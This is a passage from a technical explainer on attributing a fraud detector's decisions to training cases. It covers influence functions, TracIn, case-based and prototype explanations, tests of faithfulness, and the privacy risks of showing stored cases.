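The calculation starts with the loss $L(z,\theta)$, which measures how badly a detector with parameters $\theta$ predicts case $z$. A common choice is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the detector assigns to the case's label. The held transfer has no verdict, so its label here is the detector's own decision, and a score of 0.93 gives a loss of about 0.073. If removing a training case raised that loss by 0.05, the score would fall to about 0.885, below the threshold of 0.90, and the detector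 would not have flagged the transfer.

For a query $q$ and one of $n$ training cases $z$, the estimate is

$$L(q,\theta_{-z})-L(q,\theta)\;\approx\;\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla L(q,\theta)^{\top}H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z,\theta)$$

Here $\theta_{-z}$ is the set of parameters that training would have produced without $z$. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss changes as each parameter changes. The Hessian $H$ is a table of second derivatives that describes how sharply the average training loss curves around the trained parameters. A positive result means the case supported the decision.

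Training stops where the gradients of all the cases add up to zero, so that no small change to the parameters lowers the total loss. If one case is removed, the parameters shift until the gradients of the remaining cases add up to zero. The more sharply the loss curves, the smaller the shift, so the formula calculates the shift by multiplying the removed case's gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, which measures that curvature. It then multiplies the shift by the query's gradient to find how much the query's loss changes.

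A model with one parameter illustrates the approximation. The model estimates a typical payment from five payments of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 (in hundreds of euros), with half the squared error as its loss. The best estimate is the mean, 4. The gradient for the payment of 10 is 4 − 10 = −6 and the Hessian is 1, so the formula predicts that removing this payment would change the estimate by −6/5, from 4 to 2.8. The mean of the other four is 2.5, so the formula understates the change by a fifth. With 1,000 payments, it would understate the change by only 0.1%.

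For a detector with a million parameters, the Hessian has a trillion entries, and inverting it takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Koh and Liang avoid this by directly approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and the query's gradient. They approximate it once per query, then multiply it by each training case's gradient.

The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss. This holds for logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features, where the estimates closely matched the results of retraining. Deep networks don't meet this assumption. Koh and Liang tested one network that had not finished training, with 2,616 parameters, far fewer than most networks in use. They added a correction to make its Hessian usable. For the 100 most influential cases, the correlation between estimated and actual changes was 0.86.

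### Tracing the training run

Garima and colleagues avoid the Hessian with TracIn, which follows the query's loss during training. Suppose the model would have scored the held transfer 0.5 before training and scores it 0.93 afterwards. Its loss has then fallen from 0.69 to 0.07, and TracIn divides the drop of 0.62 among the training cases. If training uses one case at a time, each case gets credit for the change in the query's loss at the steps that used it, and the credits add up exactly to the total drop.

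Calculating this exactly would require knowing the query in advance. But each training step moves the parameters a short distance against the gradient of the case in use, so the change in the query's loss is roughly the size of the step times the dot product of the two gradients. (A dot product multiplies two lists entry by entry and adds up the results.) Developers often save copies of the parameters during training, called checkpoints, and TracIn adds up the dot products at those points:

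$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z,q)=\sum_{i=1}^{k}\eta_i\,\nabla L(z,\theta_i)\cdot\nabla L(q,\theta_i)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the parameters at checkpoint $i$ and $\eta_i$ is the step size. Garima and colleagues checked the first approximation on a network that reads handwritten digits, and its correlation with the real changes in loss was 0.978. The use of checkpoints is a rougher shortcut. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) warns that it may make the estimates less accurate. Garima and colleagues advise against using only the final parameters, because gradients are tiny by then and the results can be noisy.

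TracIn handles near copies better than removing one case at a time, because it gives each copy a share of the credit for the flag. Suppose a gang made 200 almost identical payments and all of them are in the training data. Deleting any one would hardly change the detector, because the other 199 have the same effect on it. The flag would still have happened if any one of the payments had been missing, even though together they are the reason for it.

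Influence functions can estimate the effect of removing a group of training cases by adding up the individual effects, but the estimate may be inaccurate. Basu, You and Feizi (2019) point out in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* that the formula assumes a small change in the model's parameters, while removing a group can change them a lot. They add a correction that improved the estimates for linear models.

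Both methods need a detector whose loss changes smoothly with its parameters, and TracIn also needs one trained by gradient descent. Without modification, neither works on the random forest that Weerts and colleagues tested on a Dutch bank's transactions, or on many other fraud detectors built from decision trees.

### Why the most influential cases are often odd ones

A small logistic detector shows what goes wrong when a system displays the cases with the greatest influence. It has two features with weights 2.2 and −2.7 and no constant term. The query is (1, 0), which scores 0.90. The training data include a near twin of the query at (1, 0.1) and a misfit at (3, 3). All three cases have the label "fraud". For this detector, the gradient of a case with that label is

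$$\nabla L(z)=-(1-p_z)\,x_z$$

where $x_z$ is the list of features and $p_z$ the score. A case that the detector gets badly wrong therefore has a large gradient. The table leaves out the Hessian and the step size, so it corresponds to TracIn with a single checkpoint.

| Training case | Features | Score | Gradient dot product with query | Gradient cosine with query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near twin | (1, 0.1) | 0.87 | 0.013 | 0.995 |
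| Misfit | (3, 3) | 0.18 | 0.245 | 0.707 |

The dot product makes the misfit about 19 times as influential as the near twin. The detector's large error on the misfit contributes a factor of about 6.5, and the misfit's first feature, which is three times as large as the near twin's, contributes a factor of three. Neither factor depends on the query, so the misfit would also rank high for many other flags.

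In *RelatIF*, Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020) found the same pattern in a network that classifies small photographs. They used influence functions to pick the five most helpful training images for each of 10,000 test images. Only 4,869 different images filled the 50,000 places in these lists. The network gave these images an average probability of 0.511 of belonging to their labelled class. In *Evaluation of Similarity-Based Explanations*, Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020) also traced the problem to large gradients. Influence functions and plain dot products repeatedly picked the few training images with very large gradients, whatever the class of the query.

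This can help a developer, because wrongly labelled cases tend to have large gradients. Garima and colleagues changed the labels of 10% of their training images, then used TracIn to rank the images by each image's influence on its own loss. The top fifth of the ranking contained more than 80% of the images with changed labels. But an analyst reviewing a held transfer gains little from seeing the same few odd cases beside every alert.

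Barshan and colleagues propose relative influence, which divides a case's influence on the query by its effect on the model as a whole. If $I(z,q)$ stands for $\nabla L(q)^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla L(z)$, their two versions are

$$\frac{I(z,q)}{\lVert H^{-1}\nabla L(z)\rVert}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{I(z,q)}{\sqrt{I(z,z)}}$$

The first divides the case's influence by how far the case moves the parameters, and the second divides it by how much the case changes the model's predictions in general. Without the Hessian, both rank cases by the cosine between gradients, which puts the near twin first. In the photograph experiment, relative influence picked 26,430 different images with an average probability of 0.928.

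Switching to relative influence weakens the causal claim. In the toy example, removing the misfit would still affect the query far more than removing the near twin. Relative influence instead measures which case affects the query most for a given amount of change to the model. Barshan and colleagues defend it partly by arguing that outliers do not inspire confidence in a model, which is a reason to expect more plausible explanations but not more faithful ones.

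In the toy example, the cosine also carries no information about the detector, because every gradient is the list of features multiplied by a number that doesn't affect the cosine. The values 0.995 and 0.707 are the ordinary cosine similarities between the payments, and they would be the same with any other weights. A more general formula from Hanawa and colleagues implies the same for any two-class logistic detector, provided the cases share a label. In a deep network, the gradients also depend on the hidden layers, so the cosine does carry information about the model. In simpler models, using the Hessian restores some of that information.

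### How far the estimates can be trusted

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), Basu, Pope and Feizi compared estimates with the results of retraining. They began with a network small enough for them to compute the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained the network with weight decay, a common technique that keeps parameters small, and 0.508 when they trained it without. Widening the network from 8 units to 50 lowered the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers lowered it too.

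Accuracy also varied with the query, so a method that works for one alert may fail for another. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (2017) had already shown that tiny changes to a query can shift the influence scores, especially when inputs have many features. Basu and colleagues attribute the problem partly to the sharper curvature of deep networks, but Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (2023), consider the cause unclear and examine whether the usual ways of checking the estimates are sound.

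Estimates of how much a past case affected a decision are hard to check because training involves chance. Two detectors trained on the same cases can differ because they started from different random parameters or processed the cases in a different order. If chance alone moves the held transfer's score by 0.02, retraining once without a case can't show that the case changed the score by 0.001. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a check that averages out this noise, but it took 2,550 training runs to measure the effect of removing each of 50 examples from a training set of only 1,024 text sequences.

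Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, remove the noise by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data. This also changes the question to the one a customer would ask. Earlier methods predict how a newly trained detector would behave on average without a case, while theirs predicts how this particular detector would have turned out. They treat training as one long chain of calculations and work backwards through every step to find $\beta_i$, the rate at which the model's output changes with the weight given to training case $i$. The predicted effect of removing a set $R$ of cases is then

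$$\Delta=-\sum_{i\in R}\beta_i$$

Ilyas and Engstrom tested this by removing random sets containing 1% of the training data and retraining. On an image classifier, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, the correlation was 0.97, and earlier methods did no better than guessing.

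Accurate attribution is therefore possible for large networks, but only if the training process is smooth, meaning that doubling a small change to a case's weight roughly doubles the effect. Many standard training routines are not smooth, so the developer has to replace them with smoother versions. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) also reports that whether the attributions are valid depends on the training recipe. A bank would have to plan for this before training its detector.

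Each query also takes a lot of computation, because it needs its own gradient through the entire training procedure, as *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) explains. A team with 100 alerts a day would need 100 such gradients, unless it used an approximation that covers many queries at once. An accurate prediction of the effect of removing hundreds of images together also doesn't show that any three of them mattered much. The exact effects may show that a flag depended slightly on each of thousands of cases, in which case no short list can explain it.

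Researchers can test methods that need less computation by checking whether the cases they pick have the property the decision depended on. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) did this with small language models in *Under the Influence*. They trained one model on a full collection of text and another on the same collection with all sentences of one kind removed, such as those that use "himself" or "herself". They kept only the test questions that the first model got right and the second got wrong, then checked whether three approximate influence methods could find the removed sentences.

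The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For phrases such as "there are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the relevant construction. For facts such as the capital of a country, the figure was at most 35%. For "himself" and "herself", it was at most 30%, while a simple keyword search scored 100%. Plain gradient similarity, which is close to TracIn with one checkpoint, was the weakest of the three methods.

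Many of the other sentences were related to the question less directly. A sentence such as "the boy hurt his knee" may well help a model to learn "the boy hurt himself", so a low figure does not prove that the method was wrong. It is harder to defend fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23.", which made up 22% of the top sentences that one method found for facts learned from Wikipedia. Sindlinger and colleagues blame the normalised gradients, which all three methods used, as relative influence does. Normalising removes the preference for odd cases with large gradients, but it also gives a single mention more weight in a very short text.

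### Detectors that decide by comparison

The alternative is to make the detector consult stored cases, so that nobody has to estimate which ones mattered. Su, Li and Lease (2023), in *Wrapper Boxes*, build such a classifier from an ordinary neural network:

1. Train the network as usual.
2. Run every training case through it and store the list of numbers from the layer just before the output. This list is the network's representation of the case.
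3. Replace the network's last step with a simple model that compares representations, such as a vote among the nearest neighbours.

The wrapper uses the same search that Caruana and colleagues used to explain a network after the fact, but here the neighbours' vote determines the decision. If the wrapper flags the held transfer because four of its five nearest neighbours were fraud, those five cases are the immediate reason for the flag. Su and colleagues stress that their explanations are faithful to the wrapper and not to the original network, which may decide differently. If a bank kept the original network for decisions and used the wrapper only for explanations, the cases it showed would no longer be the ones its decisions came from.

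They tried three kinds of wrapper. The first takes a vote among nearest neighbours. The second is a decision tree, in which the training cases in the same branch as the query determine the answer. The third sorts the training cases into two or three clusters and gives the query the label of the nearest cluster. Across three language models and two tasks, switching to a wrapper changed accuracy by between −2.8 and +1.0 percentage points.

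Accuracy can hide a loss that matters in a detector. One of the tasks was to recognise toxic statements, which made up about a quarter of the data. With one of the networks, DeBERTa-large, the results in per cent were:

| Last step | Accuracy | Share of flags that were right | Share of toxic statements caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 82.8 | 70.5 | 73.9 |
| Nearest neighbours | 83.7 | 75.5 | 68.3 |
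| Decision tree | 82.6 | 76.1 | 62.1 |
| Clusters | 82.2 | 71.1 | 69.4 |

Accuracy barely changed, but every wrapper missed more toxic statements than the original network, and the decision tree missed nearly 12 percentage points more. A lower threshold might catch some of them. The nearest-neighbour wrapper did catch slightly more toxic statements than the original with another network, Flan-T5. Fraud is usually much rarer than a quarter of all cases, so overall accuracy would be an even poorer measure of missed frauds.

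Su and colleagues also measured how many training cases each decision depended on. They removed cases that supported the decision, starting with the nearest, until the decision changed. For the nearest-neighbour wrapper on toxic statements, this took a median of 211 removals. When one neighbour is removed, the next nearest takes its place in the vote and often has the same label. Three displayed cases may all have counted towards the flag, yet the wrapper would usually have reached the same decision without them.

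Showing fewer cases than the wrapper used can also mislead. Suppose the five nearest neighbours of the held transfer are, in order, genuine, genuine, fraud, fraud and fraud. The vote is three to two for fraud, but a screen with room for three cases would show two genuine payments and one fraud. Su and colleagues suggest showing the nearest cases whose majority agrees with the decision. The screen then matches the decision, but the vote looks less close than it was. The bank could instead count only three cases in the vote and show them all, though this would make its decisions somewhat less accurate.

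Deep k-nearest neighbours, which Papernot and McDaniel introduced in 2018, makes this problem worse. In the version that Wallace and colleagues tested, with four layers and 75 neighbours at each, a decision could depend on as many as 300 cases, and the screen would have to show every one of them to account for the decision completely. Su and colleagues add that the method is slow and needs a lot of storage, because it has to store and search a representation of every training case at each layer.

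Comparison has a practical advantage for people who want to dispute a decision. If a customer could show that one of the payments used in the vote was wrongly recorded as fraud, the bank could correct the record and rerun the vote at once. With an ordinary detector, the bank would have to retrain it or estimate how the correction would change the decision.

### Prototype networks and their highlights

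A prototype network compares parts of an input with a small number of learned examples. In *Keep the Faith*, Wolf, Bongratz and colleagues (2023) describe how the best-known design, ProtoPNet, classifies an image. The network turns the image into a coarse grid, with a list of numbers for each position. Each class has several prototypes, which are lists of the same length. The network finds the grid position whose list is closest to each prototype, and a final layer combines these smallest distances into a score for each class.

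The prototypes come from real cases. At intervals during training, the system replaces each prototype with the closest list of numbers from any training image of its class. It can then show the user a patch of the new image beside a patch of a training image to indicate that the two look alike. A detector of forged documents, for example, might show a suspicious signature beside part of a known forgery.

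The distances determine the decision, but the highlighted patches may be wrong. ProtoPNet chooses which part of an image to highlight by stretching the coarse grid over it, which assumes that each grid position describes the part of the image beneath it. Wolf and colleagues prove by counterexample that this assumption can be false.

Their example is a two-layer network and a 3×3-pixel image in which only the top-left pixel is on. The first layer copies every pixel one place down and to the right, which moves the signal to the centre. The second layer does the same while shrinking the image to a 2×2 grid, so the signal ends up in the bottom-right corner. ProtoPNet's method would then highlight the bottom right of the image, where every pixel is off, although the top-left pixel alone produced the signal.

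In the networks commonly used with ProtoPNet, each grid position can draw on the whole image, although real networks do not shift images so neatly. Wolf and colleagues propose calculating each pixel's contribution to a distance with Shapley values, the rule SHAP uses to divide a score among features. They compared the two kinds of highlight on three data sets and five types of network, using a measure of how much the result changes when the highlighted pixels are altered. The new highlights scored more than 1,000 times as high in every experiment. They are still approximations, because an image has far too many pixels to calculate exact Shapley values.

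Prototype networks also have to be built for the purpose. *ProDG* (Borycki, Trędowicz and colleagues, 2026) reports that later designs share prototypes between classes or arrange them in a decision tree, but still need special architectures and extensive training from scratch. EPIC, a newer method, finds similar patches for a network that is already trained. This avoids retraining, but the network does not decide by comparing prototypes.

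### The representation stays opaque

Wrapper boxes and prototype networks show the last step of a decision but not the steps before it. Wolf and colleagues make this point about nearest-neighbour classifiers, which show the cases that contributed to a prediction but not how the network transformed the input before comparing it. An analyst may know for certain that payments A and B caused the wrapper to flag the held transfer and still not know why the network placed the three close together. The reason could be just a quirk in one branch's records.

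Training cases also affect the decision outside the vote, by shaping the network's representation, which determines which cases count as close. Su and colleagues kept the representation fixed in their removal test, so a case they deleted from the vote had still helped to train the network. A payment from years ago could have made A and B neighbours of the transfer without being a neighbour itself. To find that payment, the bank would have to trace the network's training, which would be as laborious and error-prone as for any other detector.

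## The objection that most detectors do not reason from cases

Few detectors decide by comparing the held transfer with stored payments, as a nearest-neighbour wrapper does. Dodge (2022), in *Position: The Case Against Case-Based Explanation*, concludes that designers should not explain decisions with similar cases unless the detector is a nearest-neighbour classifier or something close to it. Dodge cites a 2021 survey by Kaggle, a site for data science competitions, in which nearest neighbours had a share of at most 3.3%, against 74.1% for decision trees and random forests.

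Dodge gives four reasons against explaining a decision with similar past cases. One is that users seem to dislike these explanations, which is a question for user studies. The others are that the distance between cases often means little, that a few cases are weak evidence for a strong claim, and that the stored cases may be unavailable or private. A more basic objection underlies all four. These explanations imply that the detector reached its decision by comparing cases, which most detectors do not do.

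### A comparison that never happened

Researchers call an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system. Hanawa and colleagues give the example of a model that labels an image a cat because similar images it saw in the past were also cats. For most models, the word "because" makes that explanation unsound. If a bank uses a random forest, "we flagged this transfer because it resembles payments A and B" is false, even if A and B do resemble it and both were fraudulent. Dodge said, while answering questions after a talk, that designers who present such explanations "are lying to people".

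Careful wording can fix part of this problem. The bank could write "the detector also flagged these similar payments" or "investigators found that these similar payments were fraud", and both statements can be true of any detector. But analysts may still assume that the detector flagged the new payment because of the similar ones.

Better wording does not resolve the complaint about distance. A payment far from the decision boundary can change a lot without changing the detector's decision, while a tiny change may be enough for a payment close to it. A neighbour at the same distance can therefore be strong evidence for one query and almost none for another.

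Missing features make the problem worse. In the next table, the bank records how unusual an amount is, but not how well the customer knows the payee. The first two columns show how much each stored payment differs from the query.

| Stored payment | Difference in amount | Difference in how well the customer knows the payee | Distance using both | Distance using amount only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
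| A | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.61 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.71 | 0.1 |

When both features are used, A is the nearest and C the farthest, but the bank's system ranks C first. Dodge expects missing features to hurt every kind of explanation, and this kind more than most because it relies heavily on distance.

How much a missing feature matters, though, depends on what the explanation is for. The detector didn't have that feature either, so C may be a good guide to how the detector treats the transfer, even though it is a poor guide to whether the transfer is fraud. Missing features therefore weaken the cases as justification, while the boundary problem mostly weakens them as an account of the detector.

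### Explanations that refute themselves

When the explanation uses nearest neighbours and the detector does not, the explanation can contradict the decision. Dodge and Burnett (2020), in *Position*, an earlier paper with the same main title, give an example from a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The system predicts "likely to reoffend", but the explanation says that two of the eight matching people in the training data reoffended. They call this a self-refuting explanation.

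The example comes from *Explaining Models* (2019), in which Dodge, Liao and colleagues trained a logistic regression on 4,222 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and tested it on another 1,056. The model used only race, age band, type of charge, number of earlier convictions and whether there was a juvenile conviction. These allow 200 profiles, with about 21 training cases each on average, so the system could usually find past defendants with the same profile. It reported what share of them had the outcome the model predicted. The share was below half for 16% of the test data, about 170 people.

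A self-refuting explanation doesn't show that the prediction was wrong. Logistic regression learns one weight for each feature value from everybody who has it, so its prediction for a rare profile draws on thousands of people, while the explanation uses only eight. Even if 60% of all people with some profile reoffend, a random group of eight has about a 17% chance of containing fewer than four who did. In other cases the model may be wrong, because it adds up its weights and so will miss effects that occur only when features are combined.

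Dodge and Burnett separate these contradictions from explanations in which about half of the matching cases agree with the prediction. An evenly split explanation fails to support the prediction, and the remedy is to look for more evidence, whereas a contradiction must be investigated to find out why it exists.

The contradictions appeared only because the explanation was based on what people later did. The model gives identical people identical scores, so an explanation based on the model's own decisions would have shown 100% agreement every time. A bank that shows detector labels instead of verdicts hides contradictions in the same way, so it learns nothing from the agreement it sees.

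Another way to keep an explanation from refuting itself is to leave out the cases that don't support the decision. As a deliberately bad example, Dodge and Burnett take an explanation in which 20 of 80 matching people had reoffended and shorten it to "20 individuals matching this one who also reoffended". The shortened version is still true, but less complete.

A fraud flag can be reasonable even when fewer than half of similar past payments were fraud. If one payment in 1,000 is fraud, and two of the eight most similar payments were, the rate among those eight is 250 times the usual rate. That is a good reason to send the transfer to an analyst, but not to block it automatically. Whether the cases refute a flag depends on whether the bank takes it to mean that a payment needs review or that it should be blocked.

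### How much a few cases can support

Dodge compares explanation to the burden of proof in law, where standards range from speculation to absolute certainty. Someone judging whether a system is fit for its purpose needs a fairly high standard, and relying on a handful of cases is proof by example, which is a fallacy. A few bad cases don't show that a system is unfit either, since even a classifier that is 99.9% accurate gets some cases wrong.

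Three similar payments that all turned out to be fraud are weaker evidence than they look. If only 37% of such payments were fraud, three picked at random would still all be fraud about one time in 20. The cases shown to an analyst are also not picked at random, and the system's rule for choosing them may favour cases that agree with the flag.

Dodge also denies that similar cases justify a decision at all. Dodge's example is the bank robber Willie Sutton, who supposedly explained why he robbed banks by saying, "That's where the money is." This reply describes banks. A transparent answer would be that he wanted the money, and a justification would have to explain why robbing banks was a good thing for him to do. In Dodge's view, similar cases likewise describe the surroundings of a decision without revealing the reason for it or justifying it. Three years earlier, Dodge and colleagues had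 reported the more favorable view that such explanations are effective at justifying a decision but may not be enough to explain how the model works.

In *Case-Based Explanation*, Leake (2022) answers Dodge point by point and defends the more favorable view. Leake argues that past cases can give some assurance about the outcome of a decision, though not about the process behind it, if the explainer is confident that the cases are accurate and similar problems in the field usually have similar solutions. *Argumentation-Based Explainability for Legal AI* (2025), which compares explanation methods for legal systems, traces this kind of explanation to the idea that similar cases should get similar treatment, as when lawyers cite precedents. The analogy is limited because judges actually reason from precedents, whereas detectors usually don't reason from past payments.

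Leake's second condition matters for one of the studies behind Dodge's case, which explained an insurance decision by describing Claire, a 38-year-old driver who had an accident the following year. Accidents are largely a matter of chance, and Leake replies that readers were right to be sceptical. If one driver in 20 has an accident each year, an insurer with enough customers can match almost any applicant to a similar driver who had one. Leake expects cases to work better for tasks like valuing houses, where similar properties tend to fetch similar prices.

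Fraud is only partly regular. Gangs repeat methods that work, so old cases are informative until banks catch on and the gangs drop those methods, after which the same cases become misleading. A bank can measure how regular its own data are by checking how often the verdicts on similar payments predict a payment's own verdict.

Leake's other reply is that the system can take its measure of similarity from the detector, as twin systems do. The cases then provide "a level of explanation" of the black box as well as of the result. Leake considers this link to the detector essential for trust in the system, but considers any similar cases sufficient for trust in one answer. Leake also suggests explaining the similarity to the reader, which would help with the complaint about distance.

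*Comparables XAI* (2026) tries to correct the explanation after the system has chosen the cases. A reader who sees a similar case assumes that the query should have a similar value, even though the two differ in some ways, so the paper adjusts for those differences. For the held transfer, the adjustment might show the analyst that payment A scored 0.95 but would have scored 0.92 if its amount had been the same as the transfer's. The analyst then sees how much the difference in amount changed the detector's score, which the similar case alone does not show. However, each adjustment depends on the detector's scores for altered payments, so the explanation relies less on the cases themselves.

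### Testing whether the cases depend on the detector

If the measure of similarity comes from the detector, a different detector should produce different cases. Hanawa and colleagues checked for this with the model-randomisation test, which other researchers had devised for explanations that highlight parts of an image. They ranked all training cases by their relevance to a query, once with a trained model and once with a copy whose parameters were random. The random copy can't classify anything, so a method that ranks the cases in nearly the same order for both does not depend on what the model learned.

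Hanawa and colleagues' two other tests use only the most relevant case. The identical-class test requires this case to belong to the class the model predicted for the query, since a reader would find it absurd to see a dog as the reason for calling an image a cat. For the stricter identical-subclass test, they merged the original classes at random into two large ones, trained a model to tell these apart, and checked whether the most relevant case came from the query's original class. If cats and frogs are in the same large class, a frog is still a poor explanation for a cat. Similarly, a stolen-card case would be a poor explanation for an analyst reviewing a payment that a customer was tricked into making, although both are fraud.

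The tests used two sets of images, two of texts and two of tables, with 500 queries per run and ten repetitions. The last two columns give the average share of queries that passed.

| Measure of relevance | Model randomisation | Identical class | Identical subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight-line distance between raw inputs | failed | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Cosine, all hidden layers | failed | 0.871 | 0.738 |
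| Cosine, last hidden layer | passed | 0.888 | 0.636 |
| Influence functions | passed | 0.372 | 0.309 |
| Relative influence | passed | 0.779 | 0.659 |
| Gradient dot product | passed | 0.701 | 0.403 |
| Gradient cosine | passed | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Distance between raw inputs automatically fails the first test because it doesn't depend on the model. The embedding in the rumour system would fail for the same reason. Using all hidden layers also fails, which is more surprising. On some data sets, the rankings from the trained and random networks had a correlation above 0.7, probably because a network's early layers preserve much of the input whether or not it has been trained.

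Passing the randomisation test shows only that the choice of cases depends on the model somehow. A method could depend on some irrelevant part of the model and still pass. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) repeats the point that an explanation that stays the same when the model's weights are randomised explains nothing about the model, and adds that faithfulness comes in degrees. The randomisation test detects only the lowest degree.

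Hanawa and colleagues acknowledge that the class and subclass tests measure plausibility. They argue that people who see an apparently illogical explanation will assume the model has made an error and start to ignore it, but no people took part in these tests. An implausible case can also be the truthful one, since a photograph of a dog can be among the training images that most helped a network to recognise a fish. Influence functions, however, scored low because the same handful of training cases, which have very large gradients, turn up for every query.

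Gradient cosine did best, and Hanawa and colleagues recommend it. But its near-perfect class score largely results from how it is calculated, because a case's label helps determine its gradient. In a two-class logistic detector, the gradient cosine equals the ordinary cosine of the features if two cases have the same label, but has the opposite sign if their labels differ. If a past payment has exactly the same features as the flagged transfer but investigators found it to be genuine, the gradient cosine between them is −1, the lowest possible value, so the system would put that payment at the bottom of the list.

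The recommended measure would thus hide the kind of contradiction that Dodge and Burnett wanted designers to investigate. This is much like the effect of their deliberately bad template, and it raises the measure's score on the identical-class test. The subclass score of 0.753 is better evidence that gradient cosine finds relevant cases, because the large classes were formed at random and their labels could not help distinguish the original classes. Even so, the top case came from the wrong subclass for about a quarter of the queries.

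### Testing whether the cases predict the decision

Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, propose two measures that apply to almost any explanation. Their example is a system that labels a landscape "savannah" because the photograph "contains a zebra". Consistency asks whether all photographs with that explanation get the same label. Sufficiency asks whether all photographs with a zebra get it, including one whose official explanation is "contains a baobab tree". In symbols, for an input $x$ with decision $f(x)$ and explanation $e(x)$,

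$$m^c(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,e(x')=e(x)\bigr)\qquad m^s(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x')=f(x)\,\big|\,e(x)\text{ applies to }x'\bigr)$$

where $x'$ is a random input of the kind the system meets in practice. The first formula is consistency and the second is sufficiency.

If the explanation is the nearest stored case, consistency is easy to work out. Suppose payment A is the nearest stored case for ten new payments, and the detector flags eight of them. For each flagged payment, seven of the other nine are also flagged, so its consistency is 7/9, or 0.78.

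Sufficiency needs a rule for when a stored case "applies" to a payment. If A applies only where it is the nearest case, sufficiency and consistency are the same, and nobody can check the rule without access to the whole case base. Dasgupta and colleagues also consider a rule that is easier to check, in which A applies to every payment within a fixed distance. Suppose that distance is 0.3, which includes all ten payments and six more that are closer to another stored case. The detector flags only one of those six. Of the 15 other payments to which A now applies, it flags eight, so sufficiency is 0.53. An analyst who concluded from the screen that the detector flags payments this close to A would be wrong nearly half the time.

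This quantifies Dodge's complaint about distance. The test has to include payments that the detector let through. Only flagged payments need an explanation, but if a bank tested only those, it would get a misleadingly good result, because all the decisions would be the same and both measures would be 1.

The measures are harder to use when each explanation is a set of cases. Estimating consistency requires comparing inputs that received the same explanation, so each explanation has to occur at least twice. A case base of 10,000 payments contains about 167 billion sets of three, so most explanations would never recur. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that if every explanation is different, no amount of data can distinguish a perfectly faithful explainer from one that scores 0.5. Too few explanations repeated even in a test with far fewer possibilities. They used a decision tree with 2,048 branches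 to explain its own decisions, so the true score was exactly 1, but the estimate took 4,300 samples to reach 0.9.

One solution is to treat nearly identical explanations as identical. For lists of SHAP values on a census data set, this raised the estimated consistency from 0.02 to as much as 0.95, depending on how coarsely the lists were grouped. A bank could count two sets of payments as the same explanation if they came from the same clusters, but its consistency score would then depend on how it defined the clusters.

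Scores also change with the data. When Dasgupta and colleagues divided the census data into two populations with different shares of high earners, a different method had the highest consistency in each. A bank would therefore have to repeat the test as fraud patterns changed, even if it kept the same detector and explanations.

Both measures compare decisions, not the reasons for them. A detector might flag one payment because the payee is new and another because the amount is odd. If A is the nearest case to both, the two flags count as agreement. High consistency is necessary for a faithful explanation, but Dodge could reasonably reply that it does not make the detector a system that reasons from cases.

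### Newer tests

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) starts from a similar principle, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do with related inputs. In its test, an observer sees the model's answer, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly changed question. The paper applies this test to language models that explain themselves in words, and reports that observers predict better when they see the explanations.

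The same design would work well for past cases. An analyst could see the held transfer, with or without payments A, B and C, and predict whether the detector would still flag it if the amount were €3,000. If predictions were better with the payments, that would be evidence that they carry information about the detector, even though the detector did not use them in its decision. The condition without the payments is needed because many such questions are easy to answer with no explanation.

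Influence estimates did poorly in Schoenegger and Roth's gradient-reconstruction test. With two approximate methods, the ten most influential examples scored about −23 and −22 decibels, while random examples scored −2.6. At −23 decibels, the squared error is about 200 times what it would be with no examples. This may be partly due to the test itself, which required the weights on the ten examples to be positive and add up to 1, so the mix could not scale down examples with very large gradients.

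They checked the score by training the model for one more step on each set of chosen examples and measuring whether its original answer became more likely. The correlation between the score and this result was only 0.09 across all sets, but 0.58 among those that scored above zero. The score is therefore more useful for throwing out bad sets than for ranking all of them.

### Whose records appear on the screen

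Dodge's last argument is that, in practice, the designer needs access to the stored cases and permission to show them. Access is easiest when the data are in tables, as most payment data are, and much harder for a language model trained on an enormous amount of text. Permission depends on who will see the cases. Dodge imagines a robot that botches a delivery, and asks whether the recipient should be allowed to see information about earlier deliveries, and whether the answer would change if the recipient were a developer.

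Removing names may not be enough, since a combination of ordinary details can identify someone. A neighbour who knows that somebody nearby lost €4,950 to a fake roofer last March would recognise the payment. Another risk, specific to fraud, is that a criminal whose payment the bank has stopped could learn from the cases shown beside it which earlier frauds the bank has recognised.

Shokri, Strobel and Zick (2019), in *On the Privacy Risks of Model Explanations*, measured what an outsider could learn from a system that explains each decision with the most influential training cases. In their first attack, the attacker submits a person's record as a query. If the same record comes back as part of the explanation, that person was in the training data, so there are no false positives. When the system showed the five most influential cases, the attack worked for 21% of the records in a census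 data set, 24% of a set of photographs and 63% of a set of hospital records. Showing only one case still exposed a third of the hospital records.

Unusual people were often more exposed. Children under ten made up 0.2% of the hospital data, and the attack exposed all of them when five cases were shown. The tendency of influence functions to point to unusual records can also be useful, and it had revealed a fault in a hospital model by drawing attention to the records of four children. There were exceptions in the census data, where the attack exposed 21% of all records but only 16% of the records of Black people and 1% of the records of people under 20.

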